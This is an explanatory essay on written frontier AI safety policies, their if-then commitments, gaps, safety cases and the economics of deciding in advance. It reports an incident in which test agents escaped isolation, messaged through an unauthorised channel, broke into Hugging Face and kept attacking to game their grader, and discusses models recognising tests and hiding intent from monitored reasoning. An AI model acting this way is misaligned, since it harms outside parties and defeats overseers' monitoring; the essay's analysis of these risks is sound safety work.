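# Can a Written Safety Policy Make Advanced AI Safe? Documents, Commitments and Deciding in Advance

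## What is a written AI safety policy, and what does it promise?

A written AI safety policy is a published document in which a developer explains how it will check its AI models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its document a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Most of these policies concentrate on extreme harms and leave everyday ones, such as abusive or misleading answers, to other rules. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) set the scale at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model, that would not have happened without it.

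The central device in these documents is the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a certain level of ability, the company will do certain things before going any further. The promise is conditional because nobody knows when a model will reach that level. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive explained that AI models improve at a fairly predictable rate overall, but developers find it very hard to predict when a model will gain a particular skill, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Amodei asked his audience to imagine a car industry in which any new model might spontaneously gain a rocket boost. A manufacturer that can't predict when it will need better brakes can still promise to test every car and hold back any with rockets until the brakes are ready.

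### Where the form came from

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was still called ARC Evals in 2023, proposed the idea. It wanted each developer to state which abilities it could handle safely with its present protections, and at what point it would have to stop releasing or enlarging its models until those protections improved. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with the framework. It modelled its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, on the biosafety levels that the US government applies to work with dangerous organisms. Its announcement put a chess program at ASL-1 and Anthropic's own models of the day at ASL-2. Anthropic pointed out that the analogy is imperfect because nobody has built the systems that the upper AI levels cover, while the germs handled at the top biosafety levels already exist.

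OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) three months later. OpenAI graded risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own), both before and after safeguards. It would release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. Google DeepMind published a framework in 2024 that uses what it calls Critical Capability Levels. In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish policies of this kind, and four more have since joined them.

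Twelve developers had published frontier AI safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Williams and Freund also counted twelve in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* in early 2026. Of the twenty Seoul signatories, that leaves eight. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six of them as having published no such policy, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on devices.

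### One commitment, taken apart

The clearest example is version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which was in force from May 2025 to February 2026. Anthropic has since replaced it with a text that no longer contains the promise to pause. In an invented case under version 2.2, Anthropic trains a new model in the summer of 2025 and wants to sell access to it.

The commitment starts from a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which a model requires stronger protection. The relevant threshold, which Anthropic called CBRN-3, concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. To make this measurable, Anthropic imagined an attacker with funding, up to a year to work and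 no special expertise, and asked how much further that person would get with full use of the model than with the online resources of 2023. Fixing the year keeps each generation of models from becoming part of the baseline for judging the next. Anthropic conceded that the comparison is hard to make in practice and that it was unsure exactly where to set the threshold. It kept a more specific list of worrying abilities, which it treated as sensitive.

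Full testing is slow, so Anthropic first did a rough check on whether the new model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. A model met that standard if it had at least four times the effective compute (a measure that combines raw computing power with better algorithms), or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated. If a new model had five times the effective compute, for example, Anthropic's staff then had to work out how an attacker might use it and design experiments to see whether it had the necessary skills. They had to run those experiments on a copy without the usual safety training, on the assumption that a real attacker might get around that training or steal the model.

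The burden of proof in this assessment matters more than any single experiment. Anthropic had committed to show that the model was safely below the threshold, and to treat it as having crossed if it could not. Suppose the testers find that the model gives beginners useful but patchy help, and they cannot agree on whether that help is significant. Under the policy, Anthropic must then treat the model as having crossed the threshold, even though nobody has proved it dangerous.

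The required safeguards come in two sets. Under the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, Anthropic must make the product hard to misuse, with several layers of defence, monitoring and quick repair when a defence fails. It must also hire or appoint people to attack the system, and must show that attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help from it consistently. The ASL-3 Security Standard protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without safeguards. Anthropic designed this standard to protect against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and less targeted state hacking, but not against state programmes that single out Anthropic. It expected this security work to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees.

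Suppose the misuse filters are ready but the security is not. Anthropic may use an interim measure that gives the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If it cannot, it must delete the weights. If the filters were missing instead, it would have to withdraw the model and offer a weaker one. Until the security standard is in place, Anthropic may not train another model of equal or greater ability, and must pause any training run that reaches that level. Anthropic thought that the harsher steps "should rarely be necessary". Under a footnote, meeting the security standard was enough for training to continue, so a company unable to make its model safe to sell could still build the successor.

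Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decided whether the model was below the threshold and, if it was not, whether the safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel with no financial stake in the company, but the policy did not require either body's consent. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which a group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides.

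The last part is the clause on amendment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose changes to the policy, and the board had to approve them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic then had to publish the new text before it took effect. So the two people who judged a model against the rule could also propose a different rule, and the board was the check on them. A footnote to this clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection and so put the world at serious risk. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them dated between February and July 2026.

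Few of the other policies are as complete. METR went through all twelve, as they stood in December 2025, and recorded which elements each one contains:

| Element of the policy | Policies with it (of 12) | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Safeguards against misuse of the model | 12 | none |
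| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Oversight of the policy | 12 | none |
| Provision for updating the policy | 12 | none |

Only six of the twelve developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had thresholds together with conditions for halting both release and development. All twelve provided for changing the text later. The tally also overstates how much the developers committed to, because METR counted whether an element was present, regardless of how firmly it was promised. For example, Anthropic wrote that it "will" do something, while xAI introduced its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize".

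### Policies, pledges and laws

Public discussion often confuses a company's own policy, a joint pledge and a law, which differ in who writes the text and who can change it. A company writes its own policy, and its board can rewrite it. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the protocols as ones the company is "unilaterally adopting", and Anthropic (2026) still called its policy a "voluntary framework". In a joint pledge, several companies make the same promise, usually to governments, as AI companies did at the White House in July 2023 and in Seoul a year later. No signatory can change the wording alone, but nothing in a voluntary pledge compels a company to keep its promise. A legislature writes a law, which applies to companies whether or not they agreed to it. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

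The documents are easy to confuse because they refer to one another. The Seoul signatories promised to write policies, and Anthropic noted in 2025 that its policy helped satisfy both the Seoul and the White House pledges. In February of that year, OpenAI (2025) reported on its voluntary commitments partly by describing its own framework, including the rule that it could release only models graded medium or below. Two months later, OpenAI replaced the four grades with two thresholds, High and Critical, which it could do without any other signatory's agreement.

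Distinguishing between these texts also helps identify which commitment a company has failed to meet. According to METR's list, Mistral AI had yet to fulfil a Seoul pledge in December 2025, but it could not have broken its own safety policy because it had not published one. Anthropic now covers its statutory duties in separate compliance documents, so its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary text, and changing it does not change those documents.

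### What "safe" can mean

The claim that a policy makes AI safe can be read in at least three ways. The strongest reading is that a company that follows the policy is guaranteed not to cause a catastrophe. A weaker reading is that the policy stops that one company from adding an unacceptable amount of risk to the world. The weakest is that the company creates less risk with the policy than it would without one.

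Reducing the risk from one company's models, making that risk acceptable and making the world safe are different achievements, as some invented figures show. If a policy cuts the chance that a company's models cause a catastrophe from 10% to 5%, it has reduced the risk substantially, but hardly anyone would call the remaining risk acceptable. If it cuts the chance to one in a million while four competitors stay at 10% each, the company adds very little risk, but the world is still in serious danger.

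None of the first three companies to publish a policy guaranteed safety. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its higher safety levels might require affirmative evidence that a model was safe, which was "generally not possible today". Amodei told the summit that the policy was "almost certainly imperfect in a bunch of ways" and presented it as a prototype for regulation. OpenAI described its risk thresholds as speculative and its list of dangers as almost certainly incomplete, and called its framework one part of a larger approach to safety. Amodei came closest to a guarantee when he said that an ASL-3 model could be released only if it would never give out information that raises the risk of such weapons, even when world experts try to extract it. He added that meeting this condition would take research breakthroughs. By 2025, the corresponding test in Anthropic's policy used the weaker terms "highly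 unlikely" and "consistently".

The companies' own statements fit the middle reading. Anthropic summed up its policy in 2025 as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". The first version of the policy had added that other companies' dangerous models would not make Anthropic's own acceptable. OpenAI wrote that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind, as METR quotes it, wrote that the increase in the likelihood of such harm must be reduced to "an acceptable level". This is a substantial promise, since it commits a company to forgo a product when the safeguards fall short. But it covers only the company's conduct, and each company judges for itself what is acceptable.

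Anthropic has since moved towards the weakest reading. In its 2026 policy, it lists the measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do, and separately lists the more demanding measures it thinks the whole industry would need to take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. It does not commit to the second list on its own. For the most advanced systems, those that could automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic says it expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

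## Can the text of a policy be enough to make an AI system safe?

A written safety policy protects people only if several other things go right. Suppose a developer trains a model that could cause a catastrophe. The policy must include a rule that covers that kind of danger, even if its writers didn't foresee it. The developer's tests must detect the danger, and staff and executives must do what the policy requires. Finally, the safeguards must work against the attacker or model they actually face.

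Invented numbers show how quickly such a chain weakens. Say that the authors foresaw the danger in 90% of cases, that the tests detect a foreseen danger in 80%, that the company follows its policy in 80% of the cases its tests detect, and that the safeguards then work in 70%. The chance that all four links hold is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.40

So the policy protects people in about 40% of dangerous cases. The other 60% may not all end in catastrophe, since an attacker may be incompetent or someone outside the company may step in. Much of the public argument about these policies is about the third number, the probability that a company will keep its word. If the company obeyed its policy perfectly, that number would rise to 1, but the policy would still protect people in only about 50% of dangerous cases.

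The links probably don't fail independently, although multiplying separate estimates of the four numbers assumes that they do. A model with a surprising new ability is harder to foresee, test and contain, and it may arrive just when the company has most to gain from using it. Suppose that half of all dangerous models are of a familiar kind, for which the four numbers are 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, and half are surprising, with 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The averages are the same as before, but the policy now works in 90% of the familiar cases and about 14% of the surprising ones. The overall figure rises to about 52%, because the failures are concentrated in the same cases. But a company that has met only familiar models will have seen its policy work nine times out of ten, and that record is a very poor guide to how the policy will perform on the first surprising one.

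### Gaps in any rule

Economists have studied the problem of foresight as part of the theory of incomplete contracts. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1986, and Hart and John Moore in 1990, started from the observation that no real contract lists every contingency. The parties cannot think of everything, and some of what they do think of would cost too much to describe precisely. A clause is also of little use if it depends on facts that both parties can see but neither could prove to a court.

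Suppose a publisher hires a printer, and their contract fixes the number of copies, the paper and the delivery date. The book wins a prize, and the publisher wants a second printing at once, which the contract doesn't mention. The printer owns the presses, so the printer decides whether to do the job and at what price. If the publisher had owned the presses, it could have ordered the second printing itself. Grossman and Hart called this power to decide whatever the contract leaves open "residual rights of control" and treated it as the essence of ownership.

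In their theory, who fills the gaps matters as much as the wording. The publisher and the printer have opposed interests, and each can bargain beforehand over who will control what. A written safety policy has no second party. The developer writes the text, and the developer's own leaders decide what it leaves open. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a committee of the company's board oversees these decisions. A longer text would leave these people fewer gaps to fill, but it could not remove every gap, especially for a technology whose abilities surprise the people who build it.

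### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, acting on their own over many steps, inside computers that OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around the isolation, exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and looked for the answers to their test on other companies' systems. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). No human had directed the attack, and OpenAI had never intended to release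 the model chiefly responsible.

In one sense OpenAI had foreseen this, since its framework had listed cyberattacks among the main dangers from the beginning. But the framework focused mainly on release. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. This requirement extends to development only if the model reaches the Critical threshold. The harm at Hugging Face came from testing, before any release.

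Testing also made the model more dangerous. To find out what a model can do at its worst, testers remove some of the protections that customers' versions have, as OpenAI had done here. It later found that the rate at which a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same test can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not using them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

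These protections were all missing because OpenAI had built them mainly for other settings. A shared cause like this matters for any policy that relies on several layers of defence. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, all three fail together only once in a thousand. But if there is also a one-in-twenty chance that nobody has switched any of them on, the chance of total failure is at least one in twenty, however good each safeguard is.

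OpenAI drew a similar conclusion about its rules. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that the company's monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI wanted a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". By then it had paused some of its training and was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

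The text may not have been the only thing at fault. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI and the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog, who both thought the model appeared to have already met the Critical threshold. If they are right, the framework did cover the case, because it required safeguards during development, and the failure was in not recognising the model as Critical. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's specific questions about the models. The wording is part of the difficulty, because OpenAI describes a Critical model as one that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" from a high-level goal alone, and people can reasonably disagree about whether Hugging Face was one.

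People also missed warnings that they had no rule for handling. One OpenAI team saw agents using the unauthorised channel in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant the messages were. OpenAI has since made it a rule that, when the most serious kind of alert comes in, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

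Rules often improve in this way, one incident at a time, but OpenAI warned that future incidents may not resemble this one. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. He counted the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. This is one side's allegation in a lawsuit, but if he is right, the culture would weaken every link at once, and rewording the framework would fix very little.

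### Tests that leave the question open

The second link depends on measurement, and developers have run into what Holden Karnofsky calls the grey zone, where they can no longer show that a model's risk is low but have no evidence that would convince outsiders that it is high. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led the drafting of Anthropic's 2026 version.

Anthropic's tests of whether its models could help someone make biological weapons are the best-documented case. In May 2025 the company switched on its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer argue well enough that its new model's risk was low. It then worked hard to measure the risk, including through a well-funded randomised trial. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

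Trials of this sort are hard to make decisive. Suppose that 5% of beginners can complete a difficult laboratory task with the internet alone, and 10% can do it with help from a model. The model doubles the success rate, which could matter a great deal if the task is a step towards a weapon. But researchers would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. They would also have to use a harmless substitute for the real task, and readers could dispute how closely the two resemble each other.

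Anthropic's rule is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it is unclear whether it has. The rule worked in May 2025, when crossing meant adding filters and tightening security. It is much harder to apply when crossing means a long halt, because the company would have to give up a large part of its business based on evidence that convinces neither its competitors nor a government that a halt is needed. Karnofsky thinks the grey zone, where it is unclear whether a model has crossed, could be vast and developers may stay in it for a long time. He also reports pressure inside the company to conclude that risks were low.

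OpenAI was in a similar position on cybersecurity in August 2026. Based on preliminary tests, it announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for its forthcoming model Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. The evidence was too limited to show whether Astra had reached that level, and OpenAI tightened its controls before settling the question.

A low score is weak evidence, because the testers may have failed to bring out what the model can do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made this point in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, about an earlier version of the framework. He argued that no team can draw out a model's abilities as thoroughly as internet users will after release, so developers should set their thresholds low enough to allow for what users later find.

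Another difficulty is that models can often recognise tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use far better than chance, though less well than people could. A model with this ability could behave well during a safety test and differently afterwards, or hide a skill that would bring restrictions. OpenAI's agents reasoned at length about how their test would be marked. Some kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the right answer, because they had concluded that the marking software would require more than the answer. They were wrong, and the extra attacks did not improve their scores.

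The design of the test also contributed, because its many impossible tasks encouraged the conduct that made the models dangerous. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the break-in. OpenAI could reconstruct this because the models wrote their reasoning down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) points out that a model is harder to monitor if it omits its intention to cheat from its written reasoning. A policy that relies on this kind of evidence therefore depends on future models continuing to provide it.

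### Safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build

Even if a company foresees a danger, detects it and obeys its policy, the protection that the policy requires may not exist. The clearest example is protection against the theft of model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), from the research institute RAND, describes five security levels. The fifth, SL5, should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and that a company would probably need help from the national security agencies.

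Anthropic's policy implied that future models would need about that level of protection. Version 2.2 contained thresholds above CBRN-3, and Anthropic expected a model that crossed the next one to need ASL-4 safeguards, which it would describe in a later update. Staff generally understood that the higher standards would mean protecting the weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026 before setting out those standards in detail. At that point, its leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time unless the company stopped developing models, perhaps for years, or prioritized security so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

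OpenAI's framework had a similar gap. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to the Critical thresholds. The framework did require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but it did not specify how to achieve this. So even if OpenAI had placed its research model at Critical in July 2026, its staff would have had to work out most of the response themselves.

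A policy can be complete without a list of safeguards if it requires the company to stop until it has adequate ones. Version 2.2 worked roughly in this way. In principle, leaving the standard undefined then does no harm, because a company that doesn't know how to meet it may not proceed. But safety then depends entirely on the third link, whether the company obeys. The company would have to stop for an indefinite time, with no description of what would let it start again, while its competitors carried on. The number for obedience would probably be well below the 0.8 in the invented example.

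### What critics and defenders make of these gaps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would put the chance that safeguards work close to zero once AI systems become much more intelligent than people. He has argued for many years that nobody knows how to give such a system the goals its makers intend. Methods that seem to work on weaker systems may fail on the first one strong enough to overpower humanity, and there would be no second attempt. If the safeguard has a 1% chance of working, the chain comes to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.01, or about 0.6%, and improving the other numbers hardly matters. On this view, a policy cannot make up for not knowing how to align a system, which means making it pursue what people want from it. The only useful rule would be one against building the system, and Yudkowsky wants governments to impose it by international agreement.

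The evidence from July 2026 doesn't settle whether Yudkowsky is right. The hundredfold drop shows that ordinary safeguards can greatly change the behaviour of today's models, which counts against the idea that nothing works. But people can still read those models' reasoning, and his claim is about systems that people can no longer follow. OpenAI has conceded part of his concern. In November 2026 it warned that a system that far exceeded human understanding could be hard to control, even if its designers had built it to follow human intentions, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports.

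Siméon Campos, a specialist in AI risk management, argued in 2023 that these policies are a poor version of what other dangerous industries already do. A nuclear regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, for example damage to a reactor's core no more than once in 10,000 years, and the operator then has to show that the plant meets that figure. AI developers instead set a threshold based on an ability, such as helping people with a science degree make a weapon, without saying how likely a disaster would be above or below it. Campos asked whether it would be fine if only a tenth of those people could do it, and the policies gave no way to tell. He also criticized them for lacking a systematic search for what could go wrong.

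Later events support the second criticism. A systematic search for hazards would have involved asking where OpenAI's most capable models ran with the fewest protections, and its security tests would have been part of the answer. Hazard analysis in other industries is meant to raise this kind of question, though its relevance here is easier to see in hindsight.

The demand for numbers is harder to assess. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail because they understand how reactors work, and Campos stresses that nobody understands AI models nearly as well. For now, the estimates would come mostly from expert judgement. Campos answers that nuclear engineers also began with poor estimates in the 1970s and improved by making them. Even rough figures would help, because a company that published estimates for the four links would have to show which one it considered weakest.

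Karnofsky never believed that safety policies could make the risk from AI very low on their own, and he denies that this was their purpose. He wanted them to push companies into safety work they would otherwise postpone, to test practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the dangers. He credits Anthropic's policy with making its models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than they would otherwise have been. By this standard, a policy that raised the chance of protection from 0.30 to 0.40 would be a success, even though it would still fail in most of the dangerous cases.

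Karnofsky has a stake in the question because he helped design the policies he is defending. His account is also more modest than the one Anthropic gave the public in 2025, when it presented its policy as a commitment to measures that would keep risks at acceptable levels. Anyone who took that statement at face value would have expected a number much closer to 1. Neither Karnofsky nor the two critics think that a company can make a very powerful AI system safe by writing a policy and following it. They disagree about whether a partial improvement is worth having or mainly reassures people who ought to be alarmed.

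### Asking for an argument instead of a list

If policy writers cannot list the right safeguards in advance, they can require the developer to show that the measures it has taken are enough. Developers usually do this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to developing AI systems as well as releasing them.

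AI companies have begun to adopt safety cases. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes a clause from Anthropic's 2025 policy that calls for an "affirmative case" identifying the risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error. The paper called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from one stage of development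 to the next.

A safety case fixes one defect of the if-then commitment. If a company doesn't know in 2025 what protection a model will need in 2027, its policy can leave the choice open and still forbid the company to proceed without a good argument that doing so is safe. The blank in the ASL-4 standard would then matter less.

In a safety case for the July 2026 test, OpenAI's main claim would have been that the agents could not harm anyone outside the company. Staff would have supported this by arguing that the agents had no internet access, and their evidence would have been honest, because OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment beforehand. The argument would still have been wrong, because the agents found flaws that nobody knew about.

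A good reviewer would have asked what would happen if the isolation failed. The staff would then have had to admit that the reasoning monitors were off and that the agents lacked the restraints of the public product. This question could have prevented the break-in, or at least shortened it. But it takes a reviewer who looks for ways the argument might be false, and a developer can satisfy a rule that requires a document without having such a reviewer.

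One of the British air force's Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, after its operators and contractors had completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades. People who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, so they tend to collect evidence in its favour.

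OpenAI's proposal addresses this risk only in part. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run would be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. Several vetoes are better than one, but all the veto holders would work for the company that wants to train the model, so the company would keep what Grossman and Hart call the residual rights of control. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thought the full plan would be a great improvement on current practice but was still unsure it would be enough.

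The grey zone also affects reviewers, because a reviewer deciding whether an argument is good enough lacks the same evidence as a tester deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Two honest reviewers may read the same case for a biology model and disagree, and the policy must then say who prevails.

One solution is to tie the rule to something outsiders can measure. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI systems become relative to people. According to Anews, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and other evaluations.

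An outsider with access to a model could check its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, whereas Hart and Moore found that outsiders could not check many contract terms. Perplexity is less useful as a guide to danger. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents had increased during a reinforcement learning run, and a perplexity test could easily miss a change of that kind.

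## Why decide in advance, under calm conditions?

A company that cannot list the right safeguards for a future model may still gain something by deciding early how it will behave. The argument for doing so has six steps:

1. Sooner or later, a developer will have a model that is profitable to release and may be dangerous.
2. At that moment, the people in charge will be under pressure to release it, and the pressure will make their decision worse.
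3. The same people would decide better at an earlier and calmer time.
4. At that earlier time, they know enough to write a usable rule.
5. The rule will still restrain them when the moment comes.
6. The developer should therefore write the rule early.

The argument depends mostly on steps 2 and 3, which people defend on two grounds. Economists point out that what a decision-maker wants can change as the date approaches, even if the facts stay the same, and psychologists that pressure distorts how people read the facts. Committing early can also help for a reason that requires neither step. Rivals, employees and customers act now on what they expect the company to do later, so a promise can be useful even if the company would judge perfectly when the time came.

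### Plans that stop looking best

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) concluded that people who choose the best plan today generally won't follow it later, even if everything turns out as expected. Economists now call this time inconsistency.

Suppose that releasing a model is worth 10 to a company on the day of release, and that the expected harm, which arrives one period later, costs it 12. The company has a present bias of 0.7, meaning that it gives full weight to whatever happens now and 70% weight to anything that happens later. Well before the release, the gain and the harm both lie in the future, so the company values a launch at

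0.7 × (10 − 12) = −1.4

and plans not to launch. On the day, the gain is immediate and only the harm is still to come:

10 − 0.7 × 12 = +1.6

So the company launches, although it has learned nothing new about the model. With a harm of 12, it will launch on the day if the gain exceeds 8.4, but well in advance it would approve the launch only if the gain exceeded 12. A rule made in advance therefore changes the outcome when the gain is between 8.4 and 12. If the gain were 15, the company would favour launching however far ahead it decided, and would never have wanted a rule against it.

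Strotz showed that the only way to rule out such reversals is to discount the future at a constant rate, so that something *t* periods away gets a weight of λ(*t*) = *k*^*t*, for some fixed number *k*. A company that multiplied values by 0.7 for each period of delay would value the launch at 0.7 × 10 − 0.49 × 12 = +1.12 one period ahead and at +1.6 on the day, so it would want to launch all along. Such a company may care too little about the future, but it has no conflict with its later self and no reason to bind itself. Time inconsistency is therefore an argument for early rules only if the developer sincerely wants to hold back when the launch is still some way off.

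Strotz described two remedies. The first, which he called precommitment, is to remove the tempting option or arrange a penalty for taking it. In the example, a penalty of more than 1.6 on launch day would stop the launch, and the company would give up as much as 1.4 beforehand to arrange it. Strotz did something similar when he had his university spread his nine-month salary over twelve months, although he could have earned interest on the money. The second remedy, which he called consistent planning, is to accept that one will abandon some plans and to choose the best plan that one will follow. A developer that expects to release whatever it has finished could apply this by making its hardest decision before training begins.

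In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster built a theory of rationality on the most famous case of precommitment. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Elster saw him as someone who is not fully rational, knows it, and acts rationally on that knowledge. The method works because the crew control the ropes and can't hear the song. A company whose own leaders can amend its safety policy lacks this protection, because they can release themselves from the policy when they are tempted to.

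Companies less obviously have a present bias. Strotz made a comparison that suits organisations better than individuals. In it, several brothers share an estate, and the eldest decides how to divide the year's income. Each year the eldest dies and the next one takes over, with his own favourites. Similarly, the executives who write a company's policy may have left by the time it applies, or may answer to new investors.

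The example also assumes that the company counts the whole harm of 12. Suppose most of the harm falls on the public, and the company counts only 5 of it. A launch is then worth 0.7 × (10 − 5) = +3.5 to the company in advance and 10 − 0.7 × 5 = +6.5 on the day. The company wants to launch at both times, so deciding earlier doesn't change its choice. Only someone who counts the other 7, such as a government, would want the rule.

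### Judgement under pressure

George Loewenstein, who works in both economics and psychology, argued that people in a calm or "cold" state poorly predict what they will want in a "hot" one, such as hunger, pain, fear or craving, and vice versa. He called this the hot-cold empathy gap. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack for the following week. Among those who would receive it late in the afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry, 78% chose an unhealthy snack if they were hungry while choosing, compared with 56% if they had just had lunch.

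Supporters of early rules can cite this result, because the workers who had eaten made the choice most people would call wiser. But it also counts against them, because if calm people underestimate how strongly a hot state will affect them, people writing a safety policy will probably underestimate how badly they will later want to break it, and will make it too weak.

When executives decide on a launch, commercial pressure more often works through motivated reasoning than through anything like hunger. People reasoning this way look harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence than in welcome evidence, and they usually feel objective. Linda Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues showed the effect in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of students the same file on an injured motorcyclist's lawsuit against a driver and asked them to negotiate a settlement. The pairs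 failed to agree 28% of the time when the students learned which side they were on before reading the file, but only 6% of the time when they learned it afterward. Both groups had the same facts and the same incentives during the bargaining, so the difference came from having a stake while reading.

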